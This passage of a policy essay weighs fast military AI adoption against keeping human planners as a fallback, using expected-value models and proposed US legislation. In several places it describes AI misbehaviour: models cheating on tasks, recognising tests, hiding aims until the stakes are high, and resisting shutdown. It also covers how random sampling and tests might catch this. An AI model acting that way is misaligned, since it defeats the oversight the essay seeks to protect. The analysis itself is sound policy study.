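Kane and Chaudhry point out that Trump did not assign the assurance work to any office or direct funding to it. Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January memo, warns that the gap between the power to waive checks and the capacity to oversee the results will grow as the procurement workforce shrinks.

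The Pentagon is still speeding up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan dated 30 November for a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the legislation in time.

### The case for moving fast

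The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States and China are competing more to put AI to use first than to invent it. China's government steers commercial technology into its armed forces, while the Pentagon has often failed to turn experiments into working systems. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. A single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

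Delay can lead to deaths. If an AI strategist would save 1,000 lives in a year of war, as in the example of the 50 deferrals, a 15-month wait for approval would result in 1,250 more deaths. These deaths are harder to see than those caused by a system failure, but there may be more of them.

New models can also be safer than old ones. CNAS reports that after some leading models had often cheated on their tasks, OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models that misbehaved less. A department that took two years to replace a model would have to work with the old model's faults until then, so the 30-day rule could sometimes reduce the risk of misalignment.

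The armed forces may also be unable to keep working as they do now. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a Pentagon with a shrinking workforce could end up with too few people for its current methods and without the AI it needs for new ones.

The risk of defeat also matters, because a conquered country may never recover its institutions, whereas an army that has lost its planners can train new ones in about twenty years. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he is right, a democracy that lost a war because it protected human control might then lose that control as well.

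All of this more clearly supports cutting an 18-month approval to two months than eliminating a two-month test. The gain from speed also shrinks if rivals speed up in response, and Inkstick warns that the Pentagon's haste could accelerate an arms race.

### Putting numbers on both risks

Hegseth compares two risks, and a simple model can show what the comparison depends on. In the model, an army must decide whether to keep its fallback capacity for the next ten years.

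Keeping it has two drawbacks. The army fails to save *S* lives, because its staffs sometimes act on their own plans when the AI's are better. Its chance of losing a major war also rises by *q*, because money and time go to the staffs instead of the AI. *D* people would die as a result of such a defeat.

The benefit comes only if the AI is misaligned in a way that would lead to disaster, which has probability *p*. The fallback then has a chance *d* of catching the problem in time, which would prevent the loss of *L* lives. Keeping the fallback pays if

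*p* × *d* × *L* > *S* + *q* × *D*

Let *S* be 200, the number of extra lives lost in the earlier example when staffs decided every fifth case without the AI. Let *L* and *D* both be 100,000, *d* be 0.5 and *q* be 0.1 percent. The right side is then 200 + 100 = 300 lives, and the left side is *p* × 50,000. The fallback is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.6 percent.

These numbers are invented, so it matters more how the result changes with them.

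| Change to the starting values | Cost of the fallback in lives | Fallback pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0.6% |
| *S* = 0 | 100 | 0.2% |
| *S* = 2,000 | 2,100 | 4.2% |
| *d* = 0.05 | 300 | 6% |
| *L* = 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.06% |
| *D* = 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 2.4% |
| *L* and *D* = 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.24% |
| *q* = 5% | 5,200 | 10.4% |
| *q* = −0.2% | 0 | 0% |

The lives forgone, *S*, matter a good deal at the starting values, but an army can bring *S* close to zero by having its staffs practise mostly in peacetime exercises. *S* also matters less as the stakes rise. If *L* and *D* are equal and very large, the fallback is worthwhile when *p* × *d* is greater than *q*, meaning that it reduces the chance of an AI disaster by more than it raises the chance of defeat.

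The answer then depends on three probabilities that nobody has measured. The most contentious may be *q*. Someone who thinks that keeping human planners would raise the chance of losing to China by five percentage points should give them up unless *p* is above about 10 percent. But *q* could also be negative, because an enemy may jam the AI or destroy the data centres it runs on, and an army that can still plan without it would then be less likely to lose. If *q* is −0.2 percent, keeping human planners is worthwhile even if the AI is certain to be aligned.

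CNAS gives reasons not to assume that *p* is tiny. A misaligned system can do well in tests because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there, and the misalignment shows only when conditions change. In war, conditions change constantly, and the enemy tries to change them. CNAS also cites evidence that testing is getting harder. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in over 80 percent of some tests that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

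The same evidence suggests that *d* may be well below 0.5, since a staff could miss a problem that specialists with access to the model also missed. A low *d* weakens the case for the fallback without strengthening the case for the AI. If *d* is only 0.01 and *p* is 10 percent, the army would save lives on average by giving up its fallback, because *p* is below the threshold, which is now 30 percent. But it would still face an expected loss of 10,000 lives from misalignment, so it should ask whether to let this AI plan its wars at all.

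### The value of waiting to learn

The model treats the decision as final, but an army that keeps its planners can still dismiss them later. Once it has dismissed them, it cannot quickly get them back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the same asymmetry in the development of wilderness. People who leave land alone can still build on it later, but once they build, they can't restore it when they discover how much it was worth. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

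Arrow and Fisher showed that leaving wilderness alone has extra value when people expect to learn more about it, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose *p* is 0.4 percent, which is too low to justify keeping the fallback in the first version of the model. Dismissing the planners today saves 300 lives over ten years and adds an expected loss of 0.004 × 50,000 = 200, for a net gain of 100. Now suppose that costs and risks are spread evenly over the ten years, and that in a year's time researchers will have a reliable test of the AI's aims. The army has three options:

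- Dismiss the planners now, for a net gain of 100 lives.
- Wait a year and dismiss them without using the test. The army gains 270 lives and loses an expected 180, for a net gain of 90.
- Wait a year, run the test, and dismiss them only if the AI passes. The army gains 270 lives with a probability of 99.6 percent, for a net gain of about 269.

Waiting is worthwhile only because of the test, which makes it by far the best choice. The quasi-option value is 269 minus 90, or 179 lives. If the test never fails an aligned AI, it needs to catch only about 6 percent of misaligned ones for waiting to beat dismissing the planners now.

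Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that this value can never exceed the value of the information itself. In the example, the information from a perfect test available today is worth about 199 lives. If the army expects to learn nothing, it has no reason to wait. A longer record of victories would not help much, because a misaligned AI waiting for a large war would produce the same record. The case for waiting depends on better ways to examine an AI's aims, and researchers have made some progress on those.

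Supporters of speed can reply that armies learn about AI mainly by using it. That is partly true, but an army could adopt a new model every month and still keep its human planners as a fallback. Hegseth's memo requires AI systems to have parts that the Pentagon can replace without the original supplier, which keeps choices open. Exercises without AI would also help keep choices open, but the memo singles them out for a funding review.

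Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as the OECD notes. If a war is likely within the year and the planners really do improve the country's chances of winning, waiting for a test could be a mistake the country cannot undo.

### If the loss is human extinction

The model's starting value for *L*, the loss from misalignment, is 100,000 deaths, but some people think misaligned AI could kill everyone. If *L* is eight billion and everything else stays the same, keeping the fallback is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1 in 13 million, a threshold that almost any estimate of *p* would exceed.

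Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities, would make *L* larger still, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives and *p* were one in a million, the fallback would be worth 50 million lives. An army should then keep the fallback even if that meant certain defeat in a war that killed 40 million people.

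Critics call this kind of reasoning fanatical, because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh any ordinary loss, however certain. It also makes the decision depend on numbers that nobody can estimate. No army could determine from evidence whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 13 million or 1 in 13 billion, but the first figure is at the threshold and the second is far below it.

The same reasoning can also favour speed, so counting extinction on only one side of the comparison would decide the answer in advance. Suppose 1 percent of defeats would lead to extinction, perhaps because the victor went on to lose control of its own AI. The fallback's tiny effect on the chance of defeat then adds 80,000 expected deaths to its toll, and *p* has to be above about 1 in 50,000. If every defeat led to extinction, the threshold would be 0.2 percent.

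Longtermists have two good replies. One is that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities, since many of them put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at several percent or more. Under the model's starting values, anyone who accepts a 1 percent chance should keep the fallback, even if extinction is left out of the argument.

The other is that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose an army can save 1,000 people for certain. It would probably be better to have a 90 percent chance of saving 2,000, and better still to have an 81 percent chance of saving 4,000. If every step is an improvement, then after about 130 steps the army should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving an astronomical number of people to saving 1,000 for certain. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to say which step is a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can leave things worse, as in the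 case of the self-torturer. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off is also a problem, because many small risks can add up to a large one, as in Parfit's example of the nuclear engineers.

The second reply does not establish that a planning staff is worth 50 million lives, though it is strong as philosophy. The calculation kept *d* at 0.5 while *L* rose from 100,000 deaths to the end of humanity, but the two numbers are connected. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably be very good at hiding its aims and resisting being switched off, so an army's planners would be least likely to stop the deadliest failures. They might still help, for example by noticing a smaller failure that served as a warning. But if *d* for extinction is one in a million, the threshold for *p* rises from 1 in 13 million to nearly 4 percent.

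The possibility of extinction therefore gives governments a strong reason to find out how likely misalignment is and how to detect it, but a much weaker reason to adopt a safeguard whose effect on that risk is unknown.

### The soldier who dies for a small reduction in risk

Soldiers bear the risk of maintaining the fallback in wartime. Suppose one of them dies in the infantry attack on the town because the staff decided that case without the AI to stay in practice, and the AI's plan would have saved him. His family could ask why he had to die for a tiny reduction in a remote risk.

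Some moral philosophers hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, considered individually, and that small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a heavy burden on one. If the 20 extra deaths fall on a force of 2,000, each soldier faces an additional 1 percent chance of dying. If the danger is extinction, *p* is one in a million and *d* is 0.5, the chance of dying falls by one in two million for each person on Earth. Each soldier then has 20,000 times as much at stake as anyone else, and on this view the commander should have followed the AI.

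But small risks to everyone can outweigh large risks to a few. A one-in-two-million chance of death for each of eight billion people means 4,000 expected deaths, twenty times the 200 deaths that result from the practice. And if the disaster happened, each of its victims would lose as much as the soldier did.

The family could answer that 4,000 is only an average. The practice prevents eight billion deaths in one possible future out of two million, and none in the rest. They would almost certainly be right that he died without preventing anything. At the model's starting values, with *p* at 1 percent, the practice has a 1-in-200 chance of preventing 100,000 deaths. Armies make comparable trades when they hold troops in reserve against an attack that may never come, even though more soldiers die at the front as a result.

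The soldier's family has a better complaint, which doesn't depend on how anyone treats small probabilities. The army could have kept its staff in practice through peacetime exercises, where nobody would have died because the staff worked without the AI's plan. If exercises can't replace decisions in war, as Vallor suspects, some of these deaths are unavoidable. But a government that cut AI-free exercises and then had its staffs practise in battle would owe these families a better explanation than the chance of a distant catastrophe.

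### What would make the claim true

"Moving fast" covers many decisions, so Hegseth's claim could be true for some and false for others. It has to hold for each check that the Barrier Removal Board might waive.

The same inequality applies to the 30-day rule. Suppose the Pentagon took 90 days to deploy a new model and used the extra 60 for testing. Forces would keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the improvement. If that improvement saved 100 lives a year, the delay would lead to about 16 more deaths. If the delay also raised the chance of a defeat that would kill 100,000 people by 0.01 percentage points, that would add another 10 expected deaths. If testing had a 10 percent chance of catching a misaligned model that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the chance of such misalignment was above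 0.26 percent.

The claim is true of this delay only if sixty days would make a real difference to who wins a war, dangerous misalignment is very rare, or the tests are nearly useless. The first might be true in the middle of a war, if a new model countered a weapon the enemy had just introduced. It is hard to believe in peacetime, although Hegseth told officials to approach risks "as if we were at war". If the tests are nearly useless, that is a reason to use AI for fewer important decisions until better tests exist.

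The claim is more plausible for other checks. Kane and Chaudhry would let new models onto military networks under provisional security approvals with continuous monitoring, because when an approval takes a year, the software has changed by the time it is granted. They would not relax the separate test of whether a model does what its supplier claims. They argue that this testing can speed up adoption, since commanders are reluctant to use a system they don't trust.

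Testing protects soldiers as well as the public. CNAS notes that in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied airmen. If an untested system makes more mistakes of this kind, waiting to test it could save more lives than the delay loses, and the argument that speed saves lives would fail.

The Pentagon has published little that would settle the matter. In the most recent public comparison Kane and Chaudhry found, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Newer models have probably changed those figures, but nobody outside the department can say by how much. The department was due to hold the first demonstrations of the strategy's lead projects in July, but by mid-August it had missed that deadline and said nothing about their progress.

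## Proposals to keep humans able to decide without AI

The Pentagon is removing checks on AI, but some members of Congress want to write new ones into law. In July 2026, Democratic Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* with Republican Tom Barrett and two other Democrats. It would require "human command responsibility" for any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system.

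### What each clause would do

The defence secretary would have to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping each use of force. A named person would then have to justify each step, which is relevant to the first condition for a ratchet, that each step is justified when taken alone. But a commander who expects blame may find it safer to follow the AI, like the doctor who fears a jury. The clause would work better if inquiries treated carelessly approving the AI's recommendation as severely as mistakenly overriding it.

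For intentionally lethal uses, the secretary must ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Axios's *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* quotes Beyer as saying that no machine should be able to decide by itself to kill someone. Yet because the clause lists alternatives, an officer who only watches the system and can intervene might satisfy it. The clause protects people's power to stop a weapon but doesn't give them practice in making decisions.

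The clause on checking targets does more to preserve the ability to decide without the AI. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a second source, so the armed forces would need to keep some analysts and data that do not depend on the AI. That would make it easier to stop using the AI later. The checks would also expose some of the AI's mistakes, so commanders would be less likely to overestimate its accuracy and extend its use as a result.

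The bill requires only that the second source be "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", which is a looser standard than the non-AI source Axios describes. A report that an AI drafted and an analyst edited might qualify. So might an old database entry, such as the one that listed the school in Minab as part of a naval base. The clause would be stronger if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

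The bill exempts missile defence. This exemption need not lead to wider deference, because few other decisions have to be made so fast. But it also covers any other defence system that engages "weapons" used against American forces. A broad reading might include a system that fires back at enemy artillery and kills the gunners.

The bill would change little for the commander outside the town. She would have to check the AI's targets, but nobody would have to write an alternative to the tank plan.

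### When the five years end

If the bill became law in January 2027, the duty to check targets would end in January 2032, while the other duties would continue. The bill has no renewal clause. After the duty ended, the Pentagon could dismiss the analysts who had done the checking, which would again make it harder to go back to deciding without AI. Five years is also short compared with the two decades it takes to train a colonel.

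An expiry date has some merit because it would make Congress reconsider the rule instead of leaving an outdated one in place. If AI improves enough, human checks could remove more correct targets than wrong ones, as in the radiologist example.

The bill requires only one report, one year after enactment. It must describe how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but need not include how many wrong targets they had caught. By 2032 Congress might therefore have poor evidence of what the checks had achieved, though it might know how much they had delayed the use of force.

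Congress could instead make the expiry depend on a test. Officials would plant false targets among real ones and compare how many the analysts and the AI caught. The duty would lapse only if the AI caught at least as many as the analysts, and the analysts could still do the work with the AI switched off.

### The directive and the defence bill

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing rule on autonomous weapons, has lacked a clear definition. Vagueness has some value, since the right level differs between a ship under missile attack and a planned raid. But the Pentagon interprets the rule that limits its own speed, and the executive can rewrite that rule without Congress. Trump's order in June to update the directive within 90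 days shows how easily that can happen.

A law is harder to change than a directive. Beyer's bill would supplement the directive, although the defence secretary would still write the procedures.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that people be able to supervise AI systems, stop them and take manual control, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that the systems work against enemies who adapt. That same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds. Alongside these controls, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technologies.

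None of this was law in early December 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached. A Senate vote to begin work on the committee's draft had failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, because it needed 60 votes in favour. The House version contains less about AI, but it requires the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

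In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, still urged Congress to include limits on AI. The Washington Sun reported in December that lawmakers were considering further additions. Beyer's separate bill went to the House Committee on Armed Services in July. Any of these bills that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

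### Decisions reserved for people

A government can also reserve some decisions for people no matter how good the AI's record is. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would write a similar principle into American law by banning AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

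Reserving nuclear launch decisions for humans stops the gradual loss of control at its first step, because an AI's better record no longer creates a duty to defer to it. This rule also sacrifices little, since these decisions are extremely rare and it is hard to think of many cases in which letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon would save lives. An army that attacks hundreds of targets a day would give up far more under the same rule.

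But a president could make the decision personally and still defer to an AI. Suppose an AI reports that missiles are on the way and ranks the possible responses, and the president has six minutes to choose. The president would have the authority to refuse, but might lack the kind of independent reason to doubt the warning that Petrov had. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the Senate draft here by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The committee also left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

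The two leaders' statement has no means of enforcement, and a later president could abandon it. But it suggests that rivals can agree on a limit when each has reason to fear the other's mistakes.

### Exercises without AI

Militaries do not need a rival's agreement to practice working without AI in peacetime. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets, assess threats and carry out attacks manually. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee adopted substantial parts of the bill.

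Kelly also wants training under jamming and with broken communications. This prepares people for an AI that stops working, but not for one that gives bad advice. To prepare for bad advice, exercise organisers could give a staff a flawed plan presented as the AI's work and see whether anyone objects.

Nobody knows how often staffs would need such exercises. A separate bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, could help to answer this, and the committee put it into its draft. The Pentagon would have to measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it and after it is taken away, and then measure how long they take to recover. It would also compare them with people who do the same work without AI, a comparison group that the Polish study of endoscopists lacked.

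The bill covers decision-support tools, so the researchers could study planning staffs. It requires results from the long-term studies within three years of enactment. If it became law at the same time as Beyer's duty to check targets, those results would be due two years before that duty expired. The researchers will find it hard to measure people before they have used AI, because the study need not start until August 2027 and many of the Pentagon's people already use AI tools. The bill also calls only for recommendations, and would not oblige the Pentagon to keep any planners.

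### A random share of human decisions

An army could get more realistic practice by leaving some wartime decisions to people. Suppose it faces 1,000 fairly routine decisions in a year. The AI makes a recommendation in every case, and the army then randomly assigns 5 percent of the cases to a staff that has not seen the recommendations. The army carries out the staff's plan in those cases, and a panel later compares the two plans without knowing which is which. Because the army selects the cases after the AI has made its recommendations, the AI cannot behave well only in the cases that people will examine.

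If each human decision leads to 0.2 more deaths on average than the AI's would have, a sample of 50 decisions leads to 50 × 0.2 = 10 more deaths. In the earlier example of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the sample would prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The 50 comparisons would probably reveal a common fault in the AI, but could easily miss a rare one.

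| Share of the AI's plans with a serious error | Chance that the 50 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 10% |

If the panel finds no errors in 50 comparisons, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the panel recognises every error. A misaligned AI that behaves well until the stakes are high would pass all 50.

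The sample could also show a large loss of human skill. If the panel judged the staff's plan at least as good as the AI's in 40 of 50 cases one year and only 30 of 50 a few years later, the drop would probably not be due to chance. But the AI might have improved rather than the staff getting worse, and repeating some old test cases would help to distinguish the two. The army would need about 770 comparisons in each period to detect a fall of six percentage points, the size of the decline in the Polish study.

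The army could not confirm how many extra deaths result from having humans decide, because deaths vary widely from one operation to the next. If they typically differ from the average by about five, the army would need more than 5,000 human-decided cases to reliably detect an average difference of 0.2 deaths per operation.

That raises a doubt about whether the army should carry out the staff's plans at all. The panel can compare the two plans on paper whichever one is used, so always using the AI's plan would keep most of the information and avoid the ten deaths. But the staff would lose the experience of deciding when lives depend on the result, which Vallor thinks simulations cannot supply, and it might stop trying if its plans were never used. As a compromise, the army could use the staff's plan only when the AI rates it nearly as good as its own. This would save most of the ten lives,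 but the staff would get no real practice in the cases where it disagrees most with the AI.

### Limits set before battle

Commanders can also decide in advance, when they have time to think, what the AI may do. They might confine it to certain areas and types of target, cap the number of expected civilian deaths, or limit the force's daily attacks to the number of targets its reviewers can check. Under the last limit, commanders who wanted to attack more targets would have to find more reviewers or wait.

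Under a case-by-case duty to defer, each additional target may look worth attacking, even though all of them together leave too little time to examine any. A limit on the number of targets addresses this problem, but it works only if someone outside the operation approves exceptions, and does so quickly enough to avoid defeat in a real emergency.

### Moving control to the design stage

Most of these proposals rely on a person stepping in. In 2026, the Modern War Institute at West Point published the objection that a late human override may be the least reliable safeguard. Approval given in seconds can become a formality, as in the accounts of Lavender. Supporters of Beyer's bill share this concern. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War named "rubber-stamp approvals" as one way such systems fail. But the bill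 does not specify how much time or information the person approving a strike must have.

Rivals may also refuse to accept similar limits. This is a serious objection to proposals that would slow a force down in battle, though Beyer's exemption for missile defence partly answers it. The objection applies only weakly to exercises, which could help an army even if its enemy holds none, especially if the enemy can jam the army's AI.

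Those who distrust late overrides can reply that people should exercise control earlier, when they design a system, test it and authorise its use. At those stages, engineers and lawyers have months to consider what it should never do. Kelly's bill takes this approach for weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision. Before the armed forces could use such a weapon, specialists would have to try to jam and deceive it, and the testing office would then have to certify it. The office would also have to retest it after any significant software update. These requirements would be demanding for a department that wants new models within 30 days of their release.

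Control at this stage works better against known dangers than unexpected ones. Testers can check that a system stays inside its permitted area, but they have no reliable way to tell whether an AI strategist has hidden aims. A strategist that only recommended plans would not need certification under Kelly's bill, because it would not attack anything itself.

Controlling AI at the design stage also does not preserve people's ability to take over when it fails. The team that tests the software for two years gets better at testing, but the commanders who use it may never plan an operation themselves. Kelly's bill requires systems to allow manual control when an enemy jams them. This is useful only if somebody still knows how to fight manually, so his tests of operators' skills matter as much as his design rules. Testers also need experienced planners to judge the AI's plans, so moving control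 to the design stage makes a small corps of such planners more valuable.

### Whether those who die are wronged

Ten people in the example die because their case was randomly assigned to a human staff. Random assignment is fairer in one respect, because no commander can reserve the AI's better plans for a favoured unit. But the army still needs a good reason to impose the risk, since a lottery only determines who bears it.

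Medical researchers usually justify randomised trials by uncertainty about which treatment is better. An army that did not know whether its AI was better than its staff could justify randomly assigning decisions between them in the same way, and nobody could complain that it had knowingly given them the worse plan. Once the army is confident that human decisions lead to more deaths, it can no longer use this defence. It then has to appeal to the value of keeping people able to notice a fault in the AI and take over.

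The soldiers might accept that reason in advance. If 20,000 of them share the risk equally, ten extra deaths add 1 in 2,000 to each soldier's chance of dying. Suppose the disaster would kill half of them, and the sample makes it less likely by 0.2 percentage points. Each soldier's chance of dying in the disaster then falls by 1 in 1,000, so every soldier is safer overall with the sample. Ten soldiers still die because of it, but they too had good reason to want the rule beforehand.

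Actual consent would strengthen the case, though soldiers are seldom free to refuse. An army could at least tell recruits about the practice and exempt conscripts. The practice is harder to justify to civilians. People living in the town have not agreed to it, and a foreign army's ability to plan without AI may do little to protect them. An army could exclude from the draw any decision in which the staff's plan might put more civilians at risk.

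Even willing soldiers could object if the army had never tried comparing the plans on paper first.
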